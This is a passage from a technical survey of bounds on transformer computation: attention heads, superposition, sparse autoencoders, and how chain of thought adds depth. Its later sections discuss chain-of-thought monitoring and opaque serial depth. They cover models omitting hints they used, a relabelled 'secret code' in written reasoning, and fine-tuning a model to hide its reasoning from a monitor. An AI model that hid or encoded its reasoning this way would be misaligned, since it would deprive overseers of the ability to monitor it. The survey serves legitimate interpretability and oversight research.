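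One attention layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits. If $c$ is the number of ones, the heads can produce fractions with denominators $c+1,\dots,c+k$, and the numerator of their sum can be any polynomial of degree $k$ in $c$. Such a polynomial can change sign $k$ times, as many times as parity changes when $c$ goes from 0 to $k$.

Rajaraman and colleagues extend the impossibility proof to lookups and show that $k$ heads in one such layer can't do $k+1$ hops. For the ordinary induction-head task, this only means that the layer needs at least one head, so the 2024 bound is still the informative one. The new bound also depends on leaving out the ReLU network, because a single wide head could pass the whole string to it and the network could do the rest of the computation.

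| One-layer bound | Task | The layer fails if | After the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | Induction lookup in $n$ tokens | $hmp$ is below a constant times $n$ | Any function |
| Peng and colleagues | $f(g(x))$ with $n$ entries per table | $h(m+1)p<n\log_2 n$ | Any function |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | $k+1$ hops | It has only $k$ heads | Linear readout only |

### Fewer heads than the obvious construction

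Work on Markov data shows that it can be misleading to treat a construction as a requirement. In a Markov source of order $k$, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. A model that doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them by finding every earlier place in the string where the same $k$ symbols occurred and counting what followed. This generalises the induction head from matching one token to matching $k$.

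The obvious construction uses two layers and $k$ heads. In the first layer, head 1 copies the token one place back, head 2 copies the token two places back, and so on. The second layer then matches all $k$ copied tokens at once. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm that the number of heads had to grow with $k$. Edelman and colleagues reported that their single-head models did no better than prediction from one previous symbol.

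Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained such models for longer in *Transformers on Markov Data* and got a different result. With one head per layer, two-layer models learned sources of order 4, and three-layer models learned sources of order 8, the highest order the researchers tried.

They also found constructions with fewer heads. In a model made only of attention, the number of symbols each position holds can double with each layer, as the number of combined moves did in the cup-shuffling example. They give the depth as $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers with one head each. This seems to omit the final matching layer, since for $k=1$ the formula gives one layer but their construction has two. If the model also has ReLU networks and layer normalisation, three layers with one head each are enough for every $k$.

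They also have a lower bound of $\lceil 1+\log_2(k-2)\rceil$ layers for $k\ge3$. It applies only to one-head models without ReLU networks or layer normalisation, and it relies on an assumption about the form of the attention patterns. For $k=4$ the bound is two layers, which is consistent with what the two-layer model learned, but none of their constructions explains how that model does it. Someone who searched it for four heads that look one, two, three and four places back would find only one head in the first layer, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't use four symbols of context.

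## Bounds on the number of features a layer can hold and compute

Reading a network one neuron at a time assumes that each piece of information has its own component, as does searching for one head per symbol. Researchers who read networks this way find the inputs that activate a neuron most and name the neuron after what those inputs have in common. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

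*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of a network storing two features in one number. The features $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the network stores them as $h=x-y$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ then returns $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ returns $y$, except when both features are on and $h$ is 0. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, both are on, and the network is wrong, for one input in 10,000. A network that used the number for $x$ alone and always answered 0 for $y$ would be wrong for one input in 100. Sharing the number is worthwhile here because the features are *sparse*, meaning rarely on.

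In this example, the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance of $x$, however sparse the features are. A linear probe (a linear function fitted to read a property from activations) would therefore make much of the information seem missing when nearly all of it is there.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two neurons store one feature along $(1,1)$ and another along $(1,-1)$, both neurons respond to both features. But there are only two features in two dimensions, so rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that when there are more features than dimensions.

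### Storing features in nearly orthogonal directions

Suppose a layer with $d$ dimensions stores $m$ features as a sum

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^m z_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a direction of length 1 and $z_i$, between $-1$ and 1, is the value of feature $i$. At most $k$ of the values are nonzero for any input. The claim that real activations have this form is part of the *linear representation hypothesis*. The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the dot product with its direction:

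$$a_i\cdot h=z_i+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

The last sum is interference from other features. It vanishes if all the directions are orthogonal, but at most $d$ directions can be mutually orthogonal. If we allow overlaps of up to $\mu$, the interference is at most $k\mu$, and far more than $d$ directions can fit.

To see how many, we can set each coordinate of every direction to $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ at random. The dot product of two directions is then an average of $d$ random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality its absolute value exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps too much is less than $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This bound equals 1 when $d=4\ln m/\mu^2$, so the probability is below 1 and suitable directions exist in that many dimensions. For a fixed $\mu$, this number of dimensions grows only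 like $\log m$, so squaring the number of features only doubles it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma rests on the same fact about high-dimensional space.

To keep the total interference below $\varepsilon$, we set $\mu=\varepsilon/k$, which gives

$$d=\frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derive this rate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* and show that it is close to the best possible. For fixed $\varepsilon$, any linear readout that works for every combination of $k$ active features needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ dimensions. Their proof collects the inner products of all readouts with all feature directions in an $m\times m$ matrix, which has rank at most $d$. A matrix of low rank can't be close to the identity, so if $d$ is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more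 than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem then gives one readout that $2k$ other features each disturb by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these push it in the same direction, and activating $k$ of those together causes an error above $\varepsilon$.

This is a worst case, and most inputs are kinder because interference from different features tends to cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random and do not depend on which features are active, then

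$$d=\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

dimensions keep all $m$ readouts within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, when there is no other noise. For a million features and an error of at most $\tfrac12$, which is about enough to tell "on" from "off", the two formulas give:

| Active features | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
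| 1 | 221 | 153 |
| 4 | 3,537 | 612 |
| 10 | 22,105 | 1,529 |
| 26 | about 149,000 | 3,976 |

A layer with 4,096 dimensions could thus hold a million features with four active at once in the worst case, or 26 active at once on typical inputs. Both formulas give sufficient conditions, so a better arrangement of features might hold more.

Sparsity is essential here. If a million yes-or-no features can occur in any combination, recording them takes a million bits, which would fill 62,500 16-bit numbers. If at most ten are on at once, about 178 bits are enough to specify which ones.

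Nonlinear readouts can do better. A decoder that searches for the combination of directions with the smallest total absolute value recovers every combination exactly with on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. But a neuron in the next layer takes a single weighted sum and can't do this search. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each linear readout helps little in the worst case. The ReLU in the $x-y$ example helps only because we accept errors when both features are on.

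They also show that feature directions need not be close to orthogonal. If one feature has direction $(1,0)$ and another $(1,1)$, the readouts $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ recover both perfectly. Recovery requires each readout to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. A small angle between two features therefore doesn't show that a network fails to distinguish them.

### Why computing features takes more neurons

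Storing a feature means preserving an existing value. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a network needs to compute new features when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Their main example has $m$ outputs, each the AND of two input features.

The lower bound comes from counting tasks. A list of $m$ different ANDs can be put in $m!$ orders, and each order is a different task, because the next layer expects each result in a particular place. If one architecture can perform all these tasks, each needs its own setting of the weights. By the same count that ruled out small architectures for arbitrary functions, the number of bits of weights $B$ must satisfy

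$$B\ge\log_2 m!\approx m\log_2m-1.44\,m.$$

If each weight has a constant number of bits, the network needs $\Omega(m\log m)$ parameters. A fixed number of layers with $n$ neurons each has on the order of $n^2$ weights, so it needs

$$n=\Omega\bigl(\sqrt{m\log m}\bigr)$$

neurons. Conversely, $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features.

If we drop the constants and use logarithms to base 2, 4,096 neurons can compute at most $4{,}096^2/12$ features, or about 1.4 million. A million features need at least $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times19.9}$ neurons, or about 4,465. These figures conflict, since the first would let 4,096 neurons compute a million features. The conflict arises because $\log n$ is about half of $\log m$, and we dropped that factor of two along with the other constants.

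The formula $n^2/\log n$ describes how the limit grows but omits the constants, so a limit for a particular model has to come from counting bits directly. By this count, for a network with two $n\times n$ weight matrices and 16-bit weights, a million features require at least about 760 neurons, and the upper limit for 4,096 neurons is about 23 million features.

The bound still holds if the network is allowed some mistakes. One setting of the weights can work for two tasks only if their correct answers are mostly the same, and Adler and Shavit show that enough tasks have very different answers for the bound to survive. Shi and colleagues add that the error rate must be measured on inputs that switch on one of the listed pairs. If the list contains only a small share of all possible pairs, a network that always outputs "no" is right on most other inputs.

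More importantly, the bound applies only to an architecture that can perform *every* task in the family. It doesn't limit how many features one particular network computes, because a function with a regular structure may need few bits to describe. So we can't conclude that a trained layer with 4,096 neurons computes at most 1.4 million features, or even at most 23 million.

### Two constructions for pairwise AND

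Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound. Their main idea is to give each output its own small set of neurons, which they call a feature channel. To compute $u\land v$, the network might send both $u$ and $v$ to the same five neurons, each of which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$. The average of the five outputs is the value of $u\land v$.

Channels can overlap. Suppose the channel for $w\land z$ shares one neuron with the channel for $u\land v$, and only $v$ and $w$ are on. The shared neuron receives two active inputs and outputs 1, although neither AND is true. The other four neurons in each channel output 0, so both averages are 0.2, and a threshold at $\tfrac12$ correctly gives 0. If no two channels may share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can belong to only one channel. A channel of five contains ten pairs, so $n$ neurons can hold at most $n(n-1)/20$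 channels, or 838,656 for 4,096 neurons. This isn't a general limit, because longer channels can tolerate more overlap, but it helps explain why the number of features can grow roughly as $n^2$.

The full construction is more complicated because the inputs arrive in superposition and because an input that feeds into very many outputs needs separate treatment. It uses $O(\sqrt m\,\log m)$ neurons in a constant number of layers (the abstract gives the slightly smaller $O(\sqrt{m\log m})$). It is exact when only a fixed number of inputs are active, and many such networks can run in sequence without errors accumulating.

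Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, compute the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ inputs at once. They wire each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of $-1$, so it switches on when at least two inputs in its subset are active. They read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons wired to both inputs.

For example, suppose each of 4,096 neurons is wired to 5% of the inputs. About ten neurons are then wired to both inputs in any given pair. If one member of the pair is on together with an unrelated third input, a neuron wrongly switches on only if it is also wired to the third input, which is true of about 5% of the ten. The reading is then about 0.05 on average instead of the correct 0. But among enough pairs, some will share most of their neurons with some third input, and the theorem needs its logarithmic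 factors to rule this out.

When each input has its own dimension, this method needs on the order of $\log^8 m$ neurons. For a million inputs, that is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ neurons, ignoring constants, to compute $5\times10^{11}$ ANDs. If the inputs are in superposition, the one-layer theorem gives $\tilde O(\sqrt m)$ neurons, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The abstract gives $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$ for the same task, but Shi and colleagues attribute that rate to a different result in the paper, on deep networks that imitate sparse circuits with $m$ gates per layer.

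### Why the published bounds differ

The construction by Hänni and colleagues computes about $m^2/2$ ANDs with around $\sqrt m$ neurons. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks are different. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among $m!$ orders.

| Result | Task | Inputs | Neurons |
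|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of $m$ inputs, one layer | One dimension each | $\tilde O(1)$ |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of $m$ inputs, one layer | In superposition | $\tilde O(\sqrt m)$ |
| Hänni and colleagues | Sparse circuits with $m$ gates per layer, many layers | In superposition | $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$ |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of $m$ ANDs | In superposition | $O(\sqrt m\,\log m)$ |
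| Adler and Shavit, limit | Any ordered list of $m$ ANDs | In superposition | $\Omega(\sqrt{m\log m})$ |

If each of a million inputs has its own dimension, the first weight matrix has a million columns, so even a few neurons have millions of parameters. The lower bound on parameters still holds, but it no longer implies a large number of neurons.

Shi and colleagues point out that precision can't explain the differences. Hänni and colleagues allow a small error and Adler and Shavit don't, but an error below $\tfrac12$ on a yes-or-no output disappears after rounding. Shi and colleagues also note that the result for deep circuits has only a proof sketch and allows failure on a small fraction of inputs.

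### What small trained networks do

All these constructions are designed by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues instead trained small networks to compress and reproduce sparse features. The networks often stored the features in opposite pairs, like $x$ and $y$ above, or in triangles and pentagons. To study computation, the researchers trained networks to compute the absolute value, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, because this task requires ReLU. The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, but when inputs were sparse and there were fewer neurons than features, the trained network shared its neurons among features.

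According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues traced one way the network limits interference. When a feature excites an output that belongs to another feature, a second neuron inhibits that output. The inhibition can push the output below zero without harm because the output ReLU sets negative values to zero.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for feature channels in networks trained on logical formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs. The researchers classified each weight as positive, negative or zero, and searched for groups of inputs that share the same set of neurons. These patterns appeared much more often than in random weights, and in several small networks they were enough to work out the whole computation without running the network. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for the channels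 and their accuracy collapsed. The researchers studied mostly networks with one hidden layer and looked for a structure that two of them had already used in a proof, so the results are little evidence of what else networks might do.

A third line of work shows that other things can easily be mistaken for computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of these ReLUs perfectly and outputs zero for the rest has a mean squared error per feature, divided by the probability that a feature is active, of $\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083$. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs.

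Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for this advantage. The network had a residual connection that passed through a fixed random embedding. The embedded directions were not quite orthogonal, so each input leaked into the outputs for others. This made the task equivalent to training the 50 neurons on

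$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ compensates for the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leaks also fell back to the baseline when they continued its training without them. The advantage increased with the size of $M$, up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these were single training runs without error bars, and nobody has fully explained the original network. Still, removing the leaks tests the claim directly, and the claimed advantage did not survive it.

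The architecture can compute in superposition when trained with a different objective. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Ten errors of 0.3 give nearly the same total squared loss as one error of 1 (0.9 against 1), but less than a tenth of the fourth-power loss (0.081 against 1). The new loss therefore favours small errors on all features over large errors on half of them.

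With squared loss, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. With fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. Each feature switched on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features, so removing one neuron would disturb about a tenth of the features the network computes.

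The researchers also intervened on these codes by placing the activation values that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest, so the choice of neurons determines which feature the network reads. The outputs are only approximate, with slopes of about 0.8 where an exact ReLU has a slope of 1.

The network can represent this shared solution whichever loss it is trained on, but training with squared loss led to a different solution. Bounds on the number of features can't predict this because they don't depend on the loss.

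### A readable feature may be unused

Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of sparse inputs. So finding an AND with a linear probe doesn't by itself show that the network learned to compute it. To read the AND of two inputs, we add up the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is on, the two groups produce the same output on average and cancel. If both are on, the neurons with matching signs produce more, because the two inputs' contributions add up in those neurons and partly cancel in the others.

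A probe that finds "French and about sport" in a trained layer may therefore have found something that was there before training. Researchers can easily check this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Even if the probe scores much higher on the trained network, it only shows that the information is available. To show that later layers use the information, researchers have to intervene on it, and the result can depend on whether the readout they use is linear.

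### Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder

When researchers don't know which features to look for, they often train a *sparse autoencoder* on a model's activations. Its first layer turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its second layer rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, weighted by the latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature of the model. They must choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training.

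The storage bounds justify choosing a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions, but they don't indicate a particular size. For 4,096 dimensions, an error of $\tfrac12$ and 99% reliability, Vompa's formula allows about $10^{20}$ features if ten are active at once, 660 million if 20 are, and 130,000 if 30 are. Nobody knows the number of active features well enough to use such a formula, and the model may store fewer features than the formula allows.

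The computation bound doesn't help much either. It limits what an architecture can compute in a fixed number of layers, but a transformer's activations also carry features from the input and all earlier layers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a dictionary with more than $n^2/\log n$ latents is wasteful, though it may be.

Vompa points out that a standard sparse autoencoder computes each latent with one linear readout followed by a simple nonlinearity, so the limits on linear readout apply to it. If a model packs features more densely than those limits allow, the autoencoder can miss them however large its dictionary is. A method that refines its estimate in several steps might find them.

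In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that a dictionary that is too small still recovers true features, starting with the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones. The proof assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, that researchers choose the number of active latents well, and that the data meet some further conditions.

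They tested this on two large text-embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of their features.

Earlier work had found that a broad feature often splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, which suggested that dictionary size determines what counts as a feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicted that the broad feature would return alongside the narrow ones as the dictionary grew further. In their tests on geography, species and word prefixes, both broad and narrow features were recovered best at one of the two largest sizes.

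These results support training larger dictionaries, but we can't use them to decide when to stop, because the true number of features is unknown. A good score on a standard evaluation doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such tests. The theory suggests that someone interested in a particular rare feature could train the autoencoder on text where that feature is common, instead of using a bigger dictionary.

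## What depth bounds imply about written reasoning steps

The limits on transformers described so far apply to a single forward pass, which is one run through all the layers. A language model makes one pass for every token it writes, and each new token is added to the input for the next pass. A model that writes out its reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before answering can therefore do more than a single pass allows.

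### Why writing adds depth

Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers and forward to later positions. A vector from layer 10 can affect layer 11 at a later position, but never layer 5. The model then turns the last layer's vector into a token, which enters the first layer of the next pass. A computation that runs through $T$ written tokens can thus use about $T$ times as many layers in a row as a single pass.

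Take the five shuffled cups again. The prompt lists the moves, and after each move the model writes one token that names the arrangement:

| Move | Arrangement written |
|---|---|
| (Start) | ABCDE |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| Shift every cup one place right, and the last to the front | ABECD |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | EBACD |

Each new token depends only on the previous arrangement and the next move. One attention head can fetch the move if the position vectors let it find the right one, and a ReLU network can look up the new arrangement from the $120\times120=14{,}400$ combinations of arrangement and move. A single layer is therefore enough for any number of moves. Without written steps, no fixed number of layers can do the task in one pass at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

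The same idea works for any circuit. Li and colleagues proved that with $T$ written tokens, a transformer with soft attention and constant precision can compute whatever a circuit with $T$ gates computes. Each token essentially records the value of one gate, and later passes read it. The transformer's vectors have $O(\log n)$ dimensions, and its weights may differ for each input length $n$. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. The models needed only a small number of layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed altogether when they didn't.

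### How many tokens it takes

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and $n$ input tokens:

| Written tokens | Attention | Precision | Languages the model can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $O(\log n)$ | Soft | Constant | Only languages in AC0 |
| $O(\log n)$ | Soft | $O(\log n)$ | Only languages in TC0 |
| $O(n)$ | Averaging hard | $O(\log n)$ | Only languages decidable in time $O(n^2)$ |
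| Polynomial in $n$ | Averaging hard | $O(\log n)$ | Exactly P (polynomial time) |
| Unlimited | Soft | $O(\log n)$ | Any that a computer program can recognise |

A transformer whose computation is in AC0 or TC0 stays in that class when it writes only logarithmically many tokens, because a circuit can check every possible text in parallel. If the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, there are $k^{c\log_2 n}=n^{c\log_2 k}$ texts of length $c\log_2 n$, which is polynomial in $n$. For each text, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the transformer would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit returns the answer in that text. With $n$ written tokens there are $k^n$ texts, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check this way.

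Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result for polynomially many tokens. One direction is easy, since polynomially many passes that each take polynomial time also take polynomial time in total. To prove the other direction, they had the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past movements, finds the latest step at the same position and reads the symbol from that token. Finding and reading that token is much like the lookup an induction head performs.

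At constant precision, writing out reasoning steps provably lets a model compute functions, such as PARITY, that it can't compute in a single pass. At logarithmic precision, the gain depends on TC0 being different from P, which is unproven.

### Opaque serial depth

These results suggest a hopeful argument about oversight. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass provides, some of the work has to go through the written tokens, which people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative.

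The definition of *opaque serial depth* treats the whole process of answering a prompt, across all the network's passes, as one large circuit of simple gates with at most two inputs each. Some points in this circuit, such as the input and the written tokens, count as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no interpretable point between its ends, measured in the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. For example, a ReLU neuron with four inputs adds four levels: one for the multiplications, two for adding the four products in pairs and one for the ReLU.

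Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds that come from analysing the network as built. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the Gemma 3 figures below by hand. The other three come from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), whose researchers used an automatic calculator:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
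| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are interpretable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over many steps and passes both draft tokens and vectors from one step to the next. Its depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand those intermediate states, and 28.6 times if they can't. Circuit analysis can't determine whether people can understand them.

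Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for what counts. A point is interpretable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added other kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $S$ tokens of context, the depth is then roughly

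$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr).$$

With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is $60\times(48+17+17)=4{,}920$. Doubling the context adds only 60 levels, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

Sheffield and colleagues find no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Gemma 4's figure is higher, but it comes from a different set of gates and a calculator that overestimated the depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28%, and only figures from the same method are comparable. Other designs could be much deeper. Running all the layers $k$ times before each token multiplies the depth by $k$. A model that feeds its final vector back into its first layer 1,000 times, instead of writing tokens, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

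Outsiders depend on companies to disclose the depth of closed models. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

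### A ceiling of thousands of levels

Opaque serial depth limits how much sequential work a model could do without writing. To show that the model *must* write, we'd also need to prove that the task takes more levels than that limit. Tracking five cups through a million moves takes far fewer levels than a ceiling of 4,920. An arrangement of the cups fits into seven bits, so one of Sheffield and colleagues' gates can compose two moves, and composing all the moves in pairs takes 20 levels.

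Tasks that don't break up into pairs so easily may need much more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have random outcomes. A computer can do this in polynomial time, but circuits of logarithmic depth can't if widely believed conjectures are true. However, nobody has proved that any explicit polynomial-time problem needs more than logarithmic depth. The figures are therefore useful for comparing architectures and for spotting a design that allows far more hidden work than its predecessors, but they don't show that a particular answer required written reasoning.

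Actual models seem to fall far short of the limit set by their depth, at least when they have to chain facts together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts and asked questions that combined two facts. Without writing out reasoning steps, the models failed if both facts were invented, but could succeed if one was real. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could follow a link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year. Even transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got only about 50% right, and smaller ones did worse. Two attention layers can represent such a lookup, so these failures must come from what the models learned.

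Larger models do better. Redwood Research tested questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", where the model has to recall 86 and then radon. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-step and 7% of three-step questions right. Redwood's three-step score for Gemini was 34% with 300 counting tokens after the question, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), and Gemini got 18% without them.

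### Filler tokens add width

Unrelated filler, such as counting to 300 before answering a chemistry question, can help a network because each extra position gives it another place to compute and store vectors. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that this can increase representational power.

Their transformers have soft attention, a fixed number of layers and vectors with $O(\log n)$ dimensions. With polynomially many pause tokens, they compute exactly the functions in AC0 if precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it is logarithmic. Svete and colleagues later extended this to other widths and to averaging hard attention. The transformer simulates a circuit by assigning each pause token to a gate or a wire. One layer copies the gates' inputs onto the wires and the next computes the gates, so each circuit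 level takes two transformer layers.

At constant precision, the transformers without pause tokens compute a strict subset of the functions in AC0, because circuits of some fixed polynomial size $O(n^k)$ can simulate them and some functions in AC0 need larger circuits. This argument lets the weights depend on the input length in any way. For weights that a simple algorithm must generate, London and Kanade prove a weaker separation, which holds at a fixed depth and uses more than polynomially many pause tokens.

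If a prompt contains 300 dots, they are all known in advance, so the model processes them in parallel and the added computation uses no more layers in sequence than before. If the model writes the dots itself, each token is a dot whatever the top layer computes, so it can't carry the top layer's result to the next step.

Svete and colleagues also showed that a padded transformer reaches AC1 or TC1, the corresponding classes with circuits of logarithmic depth, if it repeats a block of layers about $\log n$ times. It can then track the five cups at every length. Writing $\log n$ tokens instead doesn't get it beyond TC0. A token carries only a few bits from one pass to the next, while a repeated block passes on the full vectors at all positions. This is a good reason to treat looped models differently from models that write a few more tokens.

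Brauer and colleagues tested how filler affects two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In some questions, the model had to solve a small system of equations, such as finding $3da-79$ from $ab=51$ and $da=2ab-21$. On these questions, filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The benefit on other tasks was smaller. When DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add the numbers, it improved only from 21% to 24%.

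The researchers converted the vectors at each layer and position directly into token predictions to see where the intermediate values appeared. In the equation task, the values appeared at the filler positions in the same layer order as in an ordinary pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The filler computation looked like one pass spread over more positions, which fits the theory well.

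An intervention showed that the answer depended on these positions. For 500 pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number, the researchers replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question with those from the other. The other question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and came first 13% of the time. A reader would learn nothing from the dots, but the researchers recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values across their tasks by examining the hidden vectors.

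### Necessary text need not be descriptive

Suppose we relabel the cup-tracking model's 120 arrangement tokens with a secret code and change its input and output matrices to match. It now writes, say, CDBEA where it used to write BACDE, and translates back only for the final answer. The depth, the number of tokens and the computation between them stay the same, so every bound in this section applies equally to both models. Both models need the text they write, even though only the original model's text describes the cups.

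Any reason to expect descriptive text therefore has to come from training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that pretraining on human writing gives tokens roughly their human meanings, and that other training incentives can weaken this. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this weakening out of their rule, so a model's tokens still count as interpretable if its reasoning becomes garbled during reinforcement learning. This lets a company calculate the depth before training, but it also means that a low depth doesn't guarantee legible text.

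There is plenty of evidence that written reasoning can leave things out. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on at rates that were often below 20%. This doesn't contradict the depth argument, because a model can use a hint in a single forward pass. Brauer and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help on tasks where the written reasoning is necessary. That is encouraging, but the finding is about particular models, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning a model to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

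Written reasoning may be accurate and still leave out most of the intermediate steps. A transformer that composes 1,024 moves per pass, which takes about ten layers, could track a million moves while writing fewer than 1,000 arrangements. Every written arrangement would be correct and necessary for the final answer, but the text would omit more than 99.9% of the intermediate arrangements.

We can test whether and how a model uses the text it writes by editing that text. In the example with four moves, suppose we replace the second written arrangement, BECDA, with BEDCA and let the model continue. If it reads the arrangement literally, it ends with EBADC instead of EBACD. If it uses the secret code, it continues from whatever arrangement BEDCA stands for. If it still answers EBACD, it has probably worked out the result from the prompt again, which is easy with only four moves.

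## Checking a bound's assumptions against a real model

An impossibility result for an idealised transformer applies to a real model if the idealised one can do everything the real one can, whereas a construction applies if the real model can do everything the construction needs. Unrealistically generous assumptions, such as exact arithmetic, are therefore mostly harmless in an impossibility proof but can make a construction useless in practice. To apply a bound, we have to check how each of its assumptions differs from the real model.

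### The checklist

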